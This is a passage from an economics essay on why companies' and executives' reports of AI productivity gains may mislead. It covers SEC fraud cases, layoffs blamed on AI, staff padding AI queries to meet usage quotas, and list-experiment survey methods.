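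A restaurant manager using the system could have misled a survey without lying. If the restaurant stopped paying someone to take orders and still served as many customers, the manager could truthfully report that output per paid hour had risen, and would naturally credit AI. But someone abroad, paid by another company, was now doing much of the work. A survey that added up such answers would count outsourcing as a productivity gain from AI.

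The SEC makes a similar allegation about a shopping app in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). Saniger, the founder of Nate, raised over $42 million after telling investors that AI completed purchases without human involvement. The SEC alleges that contract workers entered many orders by hand and that the app couldn't complete purchases with AI at all. He has pleaded not guilty to parallel criminal charges. Quinn Emanuel wrote in June 2026 that this was the first case of its kind to head for trial instead of settling, so a court has yet to test how far the law reaches.

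A newer case, the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), which the agency filed and settled in August, concerns money more than technology. GenesisAI raised over $5.3 million from more than 4,000 small investors for a marketplace for AI products. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed to have a waiting list of customers. According to the SEC, the projections had no reasonable basis and the waiting list didn't exist. The case shows that a forecast can get a company into trouble too. (The legal protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings covers private lawsuits, not cases that the SEC brings.)

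The settlement requires Cheishvili, the former chief executive, to pay about $109,000 in all, or 2% of what the company raised. Criminal cases can bring much heavier penalties. Carrier Management reported in April 2026 that federal prosecutors had charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which marketed itself as AI-driven. One of the charged offences carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

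The SEC is still looking for cases, and its enforcement director said in October that it was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). But none of the cases above were based on a claim that AI had made a company's own staff more productive. They concerned claims about products, investment services or finances, which investigators could check against facts, so an executive who overstates how much time AI saves her staff faces much less legal risk.

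### Comparing what companies say with their results

Companies' public statements are much more positive than executives' confidential answers. Rogelberg cites a Financial Times analysis that found 374 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned AI on earnings calls in the year from September 2024, and most described its effects as entirely positive. In the four-country survey, however, nearly 90% of firms reported no effect on productivity.

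Exaggeration could explain the contrast, but so could other things. The survey includes many small firms, which use AI less. A company may also be describing a popular new product on its earnings call, which isn't evidence of its own staff's productivity. And companies don't have to discuss disappointing AI projects, so the calls can make results look better than they are even if every statement is true.

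Comparing companies' claims with their results is a better test. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in early 2026 that he saw no sign of AI in profit margins or expected earnings outside the seven largest technology companies. The study of S&P 500 firms and the survey of finance executives, both described earlier, found no clear link between commitment to AI and revenue per worker.

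These results are evidence against large gains so far, but they don't show that executives were lying, because the results would look the same if the gains were only delayed. Spending can help distinguish lying from delayed gains. A company that praises AI on every call but buys few tools and trains nobody is more likely to be AI washing than one that spends heavily but hasn't yet seen gains, because heavy spending suggests that executives believe what they say.

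*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), a survey experiment with American and British managers, found that those who expected to adopt more AI also tended to plan more hiring. AI may have created work for their teams, or growing businesses may have had money for both software and staff. If growth explains the pattern, anyone who compares firms that talk about AI with firms that don't will credit AI with success that came from something else. Researchers could reduce this problem by following each company from before it started talking about AI.

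### Layoffs blamed on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or discharge well over 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so companies attribute roughly 0.3% of the total to AI.

The count of AI layoffs is based on the reasons companies gave. Suppose the furniture maker loses a tenth of its sales and lays off six of its 60 staff. If the managing director blames weak demand, his bank may worry about its loan. If he says that AI now does the work, the same layoffs sound like progress. The six would then be counted as AI layoffs, although AI had nothing to do with them.

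AI can also cause a layoff without having raised productivity. An executive might dismiss customer service staff because she expects a chatbot to replace them next year, or cut the marketing budget to pay for computing. She could truthfully blame AI for the layoffs, but a forecaster would be wrong to take them as evidence of higher output per worker.

The count misses jobs that disappear without a layoff. British executives expected most of their AI-related reductions to happen this way. If the insurer doesn't replace a clerk who retires, it has no layoff to announce. So the count could attribute too many of its layoffs to AI and still understate the number of jobs AI has eliminated.

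Executives' confidential answers offer a rough check on Goldman's count. American executives in the four-country survey said AI had reduced their employment by 0.09% over three years. That would be around 120,000 of about 135 million private-sector jobs, the same order of magnitude as Goldman's count. But the finance executives put the effect in 2025 at only 0.01%, or about 14,000 jobs. Both averages come from broad answer ranges and include unfilled vacancies and jobs that AI created, so neither can confirm the count. But they suggest that AI had eliminated few jobs by the end of 2025, regardless of what companies announced.

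A claim that AI caused a particular layoff can be checked against the company's later records. If the claim is true, the company should keep up its output without the staff it dismissed, and it shouldn't soon advertise the same jobs again, at home or abroad. If sales were already falling and output fell with them, the company probably cited AI because it was a more acceptable explanation than falling sales.

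Blaming AI also has a price inside the company, because it tells the remaining managers what may happen to their own teams.

### Reasons to understate the gain

Merritt and her co-authors tested how managers react to such news. In November 2025 they randomly assigned 1,995 people who supervised at least one employee to watch one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarized evidence that it displaces workers, and the control gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said how likely they were to adopt more AI and whether they would argue for it at work.

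The video about job displacement reduced the managers' intention to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, perhaps because over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI.

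The displacement video may have made managers cautious about change in general, rather than protective of their teams. Those who saw it also planned to hire fewer people, by 0.2 standard deviations, and were no more willing than the control group to argue against layoffs. We would expect managers who were protecting their teams to plan more hiring and be more willing to oppose layoffs.

Their opinion of AI also fell. Lower estimates of its benefits account statistically for about 40% of the drop in advocacy, and greater concern about its risks for another 42%. If those answers were sincere, managers who read about AI layoffs may report smaller gains because they think less of the technology. But the researchers asked about benefits after the video, so some managers may have rated AI lower on every question because they had come to dislike it. The researchers also measured intentions minutes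 after the video, and didn't ask managers to report a gain that anyone could check.

There is better evidence from outside AI that people will hide a technology's benefits when it threatens their pay. Merritt and colleagues cite a 2017 study by David Atkin and others of football factories in Pakistan. The researchers gave some factories a new cutting tool that wasted less material. The cutters earned a fixed amount per piece and the tool slowed them down at first, so they misled the owners about its value, and few factories adopted it. When the researchers offered cutters about a month's pay for showing the owner they could use the tool, more factories adopted it. The bonus didn't change the tool, so money was evidently part of the reason the cutters had misled the owners.

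The insurer's supervisor is in a similar position. If he tells the claims manager that AI saves his team of ten clerks 10% of its time, he may lose a clerk. If he says it saves nothing, he keeps all ten and has some slack for busy weeks. A survey that relied on that answer would understate the gain, and the insurer's accounts might too, because the firm would still be paying for the slack.

### Why supervisors report larger gains

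Some evidence seems to point the other way. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). Among those who had used generative AI, 85% of supervisors said it had made them more productive, compared with 75% of other staff. With samples of this size, a ten-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

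Most supervisors who spoke favorably of AI were probably not defending a purchase they were responsible for. Only 36% of British respondents, 32% of Americans and 19% of those in the EU said their organization had adopted AI, and many people were using ChatGPT on their own initiative. The supervisors were also answering researchers on a commercial online panel, so a favorable answer couldn't help them at work.

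The researchers suggest that supervisors do more drafting, summarizing and reporting, where AI's help is easiest to see. Supervisors were also more likely to use generative AI at all (77% against 62%), which may mean they used it more often and had become better at it. They were also more optimistic about AI in their field (73% against 60%), which could have biased their answers but could just as easily have resulted from a real gain.

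The mix of countries explains some of the gap. About half of the South African respondents were supervisors, compared with a quarter of those in the EU, and South African users were the most positive about AI. Based on the rates of use in each region, South Africans made up very roughly 39% of supervisors who used generative AI and 26% of other users. Even if every South African user had reported a gain, their larger share among supervisors would account for only about four of the ten points.

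Comparing organizations that have formally adopted AI with those that have not could show whether incentives matter. If supervisors are defending their employer's decision, the gap between them and their staff should be wider in the organizations that adopted it. If the gap is equally wide in both groups, the supervisors' tasks are the likelier explanation.

### Anthropic's figures about its own work

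Anthropic has an interest in reporting impressive figures because it sells the AI model Claude and applied in October 2026 to list its shares on the stock market. In a securities filing that month, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). It also reported in the filing that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

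A false number in a securities filing could lead to a very expensive lawsuit, so the two figures about code are probably accurate counts. But that risk doesn't make a company choose the most informative measure, and none of the three figures measures productivity.

The 90% figure measures Claude's share of the code. If ten engineers used to write 1,000 lines a day and now write 100 while Claude writes 900, that share is 90%, but the company produces no more code than before. The engineers have saved time, which isn't yet a productivity gain.

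The 45-fold increase does describe an amount, but code is a means of producing software, not the final product. Claude can write tests, experiments and whole rewrites that no engineer would have had time for, and some of that code will be worth much less than what people used to write by hand. METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before gives a sense of how much the growth in code can differ from the growth in what it produces. The two comparisons may start from different dates, but that wouldn't explain much of the gap between two and 45. Calculating TFP would also require subtracting the contribution of the computers that run Claude.

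The 26% is a share of work, so it can rise without people getting more done. Suppose Anthropic's staff lead 100 projects, and Claude then starts 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Claude now leads 26% of all projects, but the company has gained only whatever the 35 are worth. Anthropic also used its own models to rate whether Claude led the work, which people still supervised. Those ratings may overstate or understate Claude's role. Outside researchers could check by rating a sample of the same projects without seeing the models' scores.

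If the models applied the same standard throughout, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is strong evidence that Claude's role in the company's research changed, though we can't convert that increase into output per hour.

AI companies profit from the claims they make, but that is not a good reason to dismiss those claims. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. AI experts had expected too little progress, and the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) were the furthest off. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that level by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most,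 yet he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

Heavily discounting AI company leaders' forecasts because of their motives would have made a person's own estimates less accurate. The leaders had a reason to exaggerate, but they could also see unreleased models and knew their own plans. They have no such advantage in judging what happens in their customers' offices. Anthropic's executives may know how well next year's model will draft a letter to a claimant, but an insurer's claims manager is more likely to know whether her office will settle more claims.

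## How usage mandates distort company data

A usage mandate is an employer's rule that staff must use AI, often with a numerical target. It gives employees a reason to exaggerate their use, even though most have no shares to promote or AI budget to defend. Software counts usage, so an employee who is short of the target can't simply claim a higher figure, but she can send the tool questions whose answers she doesn't need. This is gaming, or raising a measured figure without doing the activity it is meant to represent.

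### Why rewarding a measure makes it less reliable

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides her effort between a task her employer can measure and one he can't. In the simplest version, she receives a fixed wage plus

αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where t₁ is her effort on the measured task, t₂ her effort on the unmeasured one, α the reward per unit of measured effort, and C what her total effort costs her. If she moves an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, her total effort stays the same and she gains α. Even a small reward therefore draws all her effort to the measured task, unless something else rewards the other.

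If α is zero, she doesn't mind how she divides her time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, so she does that much and divides it as her employer asks. They conclude that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if he can measure the other task well. Their main example is teachers, who might neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on test scores. Real workers also care about doing a good job, so they rarely shift all their effort to the measured task.

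Counting AI queries is also a problem because the count can rise without any useful work. Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, considers a measure that two activities raise equally, only one of which the employer values. He calls the other "manipulation", and employees do more of it when the employer presses them harder to raise the measure. One of his examples is the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers met their sales goals by opening accounts that customers didn't know about. The bank earned about $2.6 million from the accounts and paid $185 million in penalties.

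Targets with a cutoff can lead employees to do just enough to meet them. If an employer fines staff who send fewer than 200 queries a month, employees avoid the fine by reaching 200 and gain nothing more by exceeding it, so we would expect many to stop at exactly 200.

### A mandate at a medical-device company

For *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could read what employees typed to meet a target like this. On March 1, 2025, the employer, a large Chinese maker of medical devices, gave about 5,000 non-production staff access to an AI assistant that searches technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of staff had sent it any queries.

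On March 31, the chief executive's office ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month, or about ten per working day. Staff who missed the target once would get a warning, and those who kept missing it would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% had tried the assistant, and the rest still hadn't despite the threat of a fine.

Those who did use it kept close to the target. In 12% of cases (counting each active employee in each month as one case), the employee sent exactly 200 queries, and in 95% no more than 220. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries early in the month and 7 to 8% in the last few days. Of all queries, 31% either repeated one the same employee had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work.

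Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated only if the text matched exactly. They used a language model to judge whether each query concerned work, giving it the query and the employee's position, department and branch. They didn't include the date, the target that applied or any sales figures, so this information couldn't bias the classifications. The model classified queries as clearly work-related, generic (such as a question about spreadsheets), or personal or off-task (such as a question about whether cooking fish in an air fryer destroys its omega-3).

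Three people also sorted a random sample of 1,000 queries. The model's agreement with their majority choice had a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second method that compared each query's wording with descriptions of the firm and the job gave similar results.

The 31% probably understates the padding. The test for repeats missed old queries with one word changed, and the model classified a single technical term as clearly work-related if it belonged to the employee's field. Nobody can tell from the text whether an employee needed the answer to a sensible question. However, some of the flagged queries may not be padding, since some people repeat a query in the hope of a better answer, and people ask chatbots personal questions even without a usage target.

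### What disappeared when the target fell

Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 kept enforcing the old target through the end of the year.

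This confusion created something close to an experiment. Suppose average use falls from 95 queries to 60 in branches that switch to the lower target, and from 95 to 89 in branches that don't. Something that affected all the branches, such as a holiday, presumably caused the six-query fall, so the lower target accounts for the other 29 queries of the 35-query fall. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups of branches would otherwise have followed the same trend. Gong and colleagues found no sign of different trends before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it switched.

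The lower target reduced use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or about 30%. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26.0 of that decline, or about 90%. Non-repeated, work-related queries fell by 2.7, which could easily be chance, although the confidence interval includes a drop of up to 14. The 90% figure depends somewhat on the method. When Gong and colleagues let each branch follow its own trend, non-repeated, work-related queries fell by 8.7, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 73% of the decline.

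The average number of useful queries changed little because two groups moved in opposite directions. Employees who had previously come close to 200 queries in at least one month cut 39 repeated or off-task queries and 20 useful ones. The others cut 13 repeated or off-task queries and added 14 useful ones, perhaps because 100 seemed achievable to people who had given up on 200. The 20 useful queries that the first group cut may have been real work or padding that looked like work.

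Monthly sales among more than 500 sales employees rose by 7% after the switch, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 15%. A company that judged its AI programme by the number of queries would have recorded a 30% decline despite the higher sales.

The true effect on sales is probably smaller than 7%. Salespeople sent about 30 fewer queries a month. Even at three minutes each, that frees an hour and a half, or less than 1% of their working time. Gong and colleagues' estimates of how sales varied from month to month with each kind of query also imply a gain of only about 0.7%. Some of the freed time may have been unusually valuable, because the rush to meet the usage target came at the end of the month, when salespeople may also be trying to close deals, but this would have to explain most of a 7% effect.

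The sales staff worked in only eight branches, although leaving out any one branch changed the results little. Nobody measured the output of the engineers, technical staff or administrators. The data also come from a single company whose mandate included a fine and a cutoff, so a firm that merely praises heavy users might see much less gaming.

### Use that might not have started otherwise

The mandate also achieved some of what the company wanted. The share of staff who had ever used the assistant rose by 31 percentage points in April. There is no comparison group, because the company imposed the target everywhere at once, and some people would have tried a month-old tool anyway, but such a sudden jump is hard to explain without the mandate.

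Much of the use was apparently real, too. More than two-thirds of queries under the 200 target were work-related and not repeats. Lowering the target to 100 didn't clearly reduce useful queries, and the number with the highest score for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5 a month. In a quarter of cases under the new target, active employees sent more than 110 queries, though they didn't have to.

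Evidence from other countries, including surveys in Denmark, also links encouragement with use. In a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees, analyzed in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), those who said their employer had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. But a clear strategy isn't a mandate. Employees who got useful feedback from their managers were the most likely to see a clear strategy, and frequent users who saw no clear strategy reported more burnout. An employer might therefore get much of the benefit of a mandate by explaining what the tool is good for, without creating a number for employees to game.

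### How to detect gaming

A researcher with a company's logs can look for the same signs that Gong and colleagues found.

| Sign | Target of 200 | Target of 100 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active employees exactly on target | 12% | 11% | They do useful work but stop when they reach it |
| Active employees more than 10% above target | 5% | 25% | Few people need the tool that often |
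| Repeated or off-task queries | 31% | 18% | Retrying for a better answer, or curiosity |
| End-of-month surge | Strong | Weaker | Some work, such as monthly reports, really is due then |

The test for bunching compares the number of users at the target with the numbers just above and below it. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 users sets a target of 200 queries. About 30 users fall into each nearby range of ten queries, such as 190 to 199 or 210 to 219, but 150 fall between 200 and 209. About 120 of those 150, or 12% of all users, are probably there because of the target. If the spike moves when the target moves, the target is almost certainly the cause. At the medical-device company, the spike stayed near 200 in each branch until that branch's target changed, then moved towards 100.

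Bunching shows that people are responding to the target, but neither bunching nor timing shows that their queries are worthless. Ordinary deadlines could also raise queries at the end of the month, so the insurer could check whether claims peak then too. If queries double in the last week and claims don't, the target is the more likely cause.

Reading employees' queries gives the most direct evidence of waste, but it may work only once. Employees who learn that someone checks the text can write padding that sounds like work, or have another chatbot write it. Lowering the target for some teams is harder to game, because it shows which queries people stop sending when they no longer have to. The company also needs to record the teams' output to know whether losing those queries cost it anything valuable.

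### Leaderboards and spending caps

Some technology companies went beyond setting a minimum and ranked their staff by how much AI they used. They often counted tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that AI companies bill for. Using as many tokens as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing". A leaderboard has no cutoff, so no amount of use is enough, and gaming can't be detected by looking for employees bunched just above a required level.

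Amazon aimed to have more than 80% of its developers use AI each week (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). An internal leaderboard called Kirorank also scored staff on their activity. Employees reportedly set AI agents to work on meaningless tasks to climb it, and Amazon dropped it in May (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Amazon said the leaderboard had never been a formal or approved tool. Agents make gaming much easier because they can run up a large bill while the user does something else, whereas the medical-device staff had to type their own padding, which limited how much they produced.

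In October, Amazon published new guidance for its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). In it, Terkowitz calls token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" and warns against making them targets. But he also writes that they correlate well with the outputs that matter. He advises managers to find out why the lightest users avoid AI and whether the heaviest users are delivering more.

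The second check is sensible, but the correlation is less reassuring than it sounds. If the outputs include code changes, some correlation is automatic, because the agents that use the tokens also write the code. At the medical-device company, where sales provided an independent measure, the total number of queries had no significant relationship with sales. That total combined useful queries, which were associated with higher sales, and padding, which was associated with lower sales.

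The guidance also encourages engineers to report disappointing results. If AI doesn't help with their work, that is "a finding, not a failing", and they should document it and tell their manager. Engineers may not believe this, since the memo also says it is appropriate to consider usage figures when thinking about careers.

Other companies changed course because of cost. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reported in June that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping employees' AI use, and that the heaviest-spending firms paid $7,500 per employee per month. A cap can instead make company logs understate AI use, because employees who reach their limit may switch to personal accounts.

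Americans' hours of AI use fell last summer, while their reported time savings barely changed. People may have stopped sending pointless queries after these reversals, but noise in the surveys is a likelier explanation because few Americans work at companies with leaderboards.

### From usage logs to survey answers

An inflated log affects a forecast only if somebody turns it into a claim about productivity. Suppose the insurer requires its ten claims clerks to send 200 queries a month each. The claims manager tells her director that the team used AI 2,000 times. He assumes that each use saves five minutes, which gives a saving of 167 hours, or almost 10% of the team's paid time. If 31% of the queries were padding, the saving is 115 hours on the same assumption, or less than 7%. The chief executive hears "almost 10%" and repeats it in a central bank's survey. The figure is at least 45% too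 high, although nobody lied to her. The calculation also leaves out the time the clerks spent on padding and counts every saved minute as output.

The evidence gets weaker at each step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A target inflates the logs | Strong at one company, where researchers read the queries; news reports from Amazon |
| Managers rely on the logs | Amazon advises them to, with care; nobody has measured how much padding misleads them |
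| Managers give executives an inflated gain | No direct evidence, though some have a motive |
| Executives repeat it in a survey | No direct evidence |

Mandates can also affect surveys directly, not only through managers. If a firm's employees use AI only to fill a quota, its bookkeeper can still truthfully tell the Census Bureau that the business uses AI. A clerk who spends half an hour a day using AI just to meet the quota can truthfully report half an hour of use. Both answers make AI look more widespread, but they don't raise the estimated time saving, and they lower the estimated saving per hour of use.

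The clerk may overstate the time she saves because she feels she ought to report a benefit from something her employer makes her do. Makridis found that frequent users who trusted their leaders reported larger productivity gains, by 0.61 to 0.72 standard deviations. Good leaders may help people use AI well, or loyal employees may repeat what their leaders say about it. Both trust and productivity gains were self-reported, so the survey can't separate the two explanations.

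Many executives in the four-country survey reported no effect, which is evidence that inflated usage logs had not affected most survey answers by January 2026. But that was before Amazon dropped its leaderboard and other companies began capping use. Executives' reported gains have risen slightly since then. Better tools could easily explain the rise, but so could executives at a few more firms having seen an impressive usage report.

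## List experiments

A claims manager who exaggerates what AI has done for her team might tell the truth if nobody could trace the answer to her. A list experiment offers this protection by asking people how many statements on a list are true, without asking which ones. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, trace its use in political science to a 1991 American survey on race. Interviewers read half the respondents a list of three things that might make people angry, such as a higher gasoline tax. They read the other half the same list plus a black family moving in next door. Respondents said only how many of the things upset them.

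### How a count hides an answer

Suppose researchers want to know how many finance chiefs would privately agree with the statement "AI has not raised output per worker at my firm". This is the sensitive item. They could proceed as follows:

1. Write three harmless statements, such as that the firm raised its prices last year, that it owns its main building, and that it has changed banks in the past five years.
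2. Split the finance chiefs into two groups at random.
3. Give one group a short list with only the harmless statements, and the other a long list that also includes the statement about AI.
4. Ask everyone how many of the statements are true of their firm.
5. Subtract one average from the other:

share who agree = mean count on the long list − mean count on the short list

If counts average 1.75 on the long list and 1.40 on the short list, the estimate is that the AI statement applies to 35% of finance chiefs. Each count on the long list is the number of harmless statements that apply, plus one if the AI statement does. Because the groups are split at random, the average number of harmless statements that apply is about the same in both, so subtracting one average from the other cancels it out.

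The furniture maker's finance chief might answer "two" because her firm raised its prices and owns its building, or because it raised its prices and got nothing from AI. No one can tell which, and the researchers learn only the share for the whole group. If 20% of finance chiefs say their firms got nothing from AI when asked directly, and the list gives 35%, the researchers would estimate that another 15% believe this but won't say so openly.

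Like ordinary anonymity, this protection doesn't remove bias from self-image. Bursztyn and colleagues also warn that such an obvious effort to hide answers can make respondents more suspicious of the question.

### When the subtraction goes wrong

Apart from chance error, the estimate is right if people are split into groups at random, the AI statement doesn't change their answers to the harmless statements, and they give truthful counts. Researchers can guarantee only the random split.

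A badly chosen harmless statement can break the condition that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change answers to the others. If the harmless statement is "my firm bought new equipment last year", an executive who has just read the statement about AI may decide that software counts as equipment. Her count then goes up for a reason unrelated to output per worker.

Executives find it hardest to answer truthfully when their count is at either end of the scale. If all three harmless statements apply to a firm and AI hasn't helped it, the truthful answer is four, which reveals that AI hasn't helped. Answering three to hide this creates a ceiling effect. When each harmless statement is true of half the firms and the statements are unrelated, all three apply to one firm in eight. If every executive who should answer four answered three, and AI hadn't helped 35% of firms, the estimate would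 be about 31%. A floor effect can occur when the harmless statements apply to almost no firms, because even an answer of one then looks like an admission.

Researchers reduce both effects by including one statement that is true of most people, one that is true of few, and two that are rarely true together. If they took this so far that exactly two of the harmless statements were true at every firm, the estimate would be very precise, but anyone who answered three would reveal that the sensitive statement was true as well.

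Blair and Imai devised a test for whether the AI statement has changed the other answers. Adding a statement can raise an honest person's count by one or leave it alone, but can't lower it. So the share of people who answer zero shouldn't be higher on the long list, except by chance. More generally, for any harmless count y,

share with count y who agree = share at or below y on the short list − share at or below y on the long list

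If 10% answer zero on the short list and 12% on the long one, the estimated share of people who agree with the AI statement but none of the harmless ones is −2%, which is impossible. A similar formula gives the shares who disagree with the AI statement. The test checks whether any share is too far below zero to be due to chance. In an example from Blair and Imai (2022), in *List Experiments*, one share was −1.7%, with a p-value of 0.022. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the AI statement could change some answers without making any share negative.

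Careless answers are a separate problem. A person who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four. She therefore adds half a point to the difference, as if she had a 50% chance of agreeing. If a fraction p of respondents in both groups answer this way, the expected estimate is

(1 − p) × true share + p × 50%

If the true share is 10% and one respondent in ten answers carelessly, the list gives 14%. This increase looks just like people revealing something they had hidden. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (An and Liu, 2020) tested the method's assumptions on data from five published articles, allowing for some careless answers, and found violations in most of the applications.

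### How many executives it would take

The harmless statements also add variation that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose 750 executives take part, 375 in each group, and the counts have a variance of 0.75 in both. (Three unrelated statements that are each true of half the firms would give this variance.) The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.75/375 + 0.75/375) = 1.96 × 0.063 = 0.124, or about 12 points

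If all 750 answered a direct question and 20% agreed, it would be

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/750) = 1.96 × 0.015 = 0.029, or about 3 points

A list experiment would need about 14,000 executives to be as precise as the direct question. The gap can be wider in practice. In the 1991 race survey, Blair and Imai put the standard error at 0.050 for the list experiment and 0.007 for a direct question with the same sample and estimate.

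The estimate of 35% has a margin of 12 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 47%. That range just excludes the direct answer of 20%, but a bias of ten points would be too small to detect. Most biases seem to be smaller than that. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias was typically below ten points, and near zero on some subjects. They conclude that at the usual sample sizes direct questions are more accurate overall, even if the list has no bias. For the 750 executives, the list would be the better choice only if direct answers were off by more than about six points.

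A double list experiment gives a more precise estimate from the same respondents. Everyone answers two lists with different harmless statements, and the sensitive item appears on one of them, chosen at random. Each list gives an estimate, and the researchers average the two. If counts on the two lists are unrelated, the margin of error for 750 executives falls from 12.4 points to 8.8, the same as doubling the sample.

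Researchers can also combine the list with a direct question. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2014), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, take people who admit something openly at their word, and use the list only for the rest:

share = share who admit it + share who don't × difference in mean counts among those who don't

If 20% of the executives admit that AI hasn't helped and the counts of the others differ by 0.19, the estimate is again 35%, and the margin falls only from 12.4 points to 11.3. This method also assumes that nobody makes a false admission, which is doubtful for AI. The supervisor who wants to keep all ten of his clerks has a reason to say that AI hasn't helped when it has. Asking directly does provide another check, though, because people who openly agree with the statement should average exactly one more on the long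 list than on the short one.

The table shows the margins for several groups that researchers have surveyed or could survey about AI, assuming the same variance and 20% agreement.

| Respondents | Single list | Double list | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750, about as many as in the finance executives' AI survey | 12.4 points | 8.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 2,000, as in Merritt and colleagues' experiment with managers | 7.6 points | 5.4 points | 1.8 points |
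| 2,500, the full CFO Survey panel | 6.8 points | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 6,000, as in the four-country executive survey | 4.4 points | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |

The *AI Survey Appendix* gives the panel's size, though many members would probably not answer. Only the four-country survey among these could reliably detect a five-point bias, and it would need a double list to do so.

### From a share to the size of a gain

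A list experiment estimates how many people agree with a statement. If 35% of finance chiefs agree that AI hasn't raised output per worker, the firms of the other 65% could have gained 0.5% or 15%. To estimate the average gain, researchers would need several statements with different thresholds. These shares are invented:

| "AI has raised output per worker at my firm by..." | Share who agree |
|---|---|
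| any amount | 65% |
| more than 1% | 45% |
| more than 5% | 10% |
| more than 10% | 2% |

The average gain is the area under these shares. Between 0 and 1%, the share of firms averages about 55% (halfway between 65% and 45%), which contributes 0.55 percentage points. The four points between 1% and 5% contribute 27.5% × 4, or 1.1 percentage points, and the five points between 5% and 10% contribute 6% × 5, or 0.3 percentage points. The total is 1.95%, leaving out any firms where output per worker fell and any gains beyond 10%.

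The errors add up in the same way. If the researchers split 750 executives into five equal groups, giving one the short list and each of the other four a list with a different threshold, the margin of error on the average gain is about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.2-point gap between the finance executives' reported and implied gains for 2025. The margin would fall to about 0.7 points if every executive answered four separate lists, each with its own harmless statements. But some executives would then see several nearly identical claims about AI among statements about banks and buildings, and would easily guess the survey's purpose.

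### What list experiments have found about AI

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. These workers have an obvious reason to hide AI use, because using a chatbot to answer may break a study's rules. In July 2026, the researchers asked a random 504 workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 answered a double list, which produced an estimate of 14.2%. The difference was not statistically significant. The list's confidence interval ran from 9.7% to 18.7%, wider than the direct question's 8.7% to 14.3%, even though about four times as many people answered the list.

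The experiment was carefully designed, and workers had to get a practice count right before they started. Only about 5% gave the highest possible answer on a short list, and the Blair-Imai test found no sign that the AI statement had changed answers about the other statements. The simplest reading is that few workers were hiding AI use, but the two intervals together are compatible with a true difference of about −2 to +8 points. At the upper end, two in five of the workers who had used AI would have been denying it. The whole observed gap would also appear if nobody lied but about 8% of workers picked their numbers at random.

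Sehgal and co-authors also had records of actual use for a different group. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with those workers' Prolific records and found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study.

The 408 users differed from the surveyed workers, so the results don't show that most users lied, even on the list. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 63% of the surveyed workers who answered a follow-up question. They had also volunteered their records twice, and about half lived in the United States, compared with a quarter of those surveyed.

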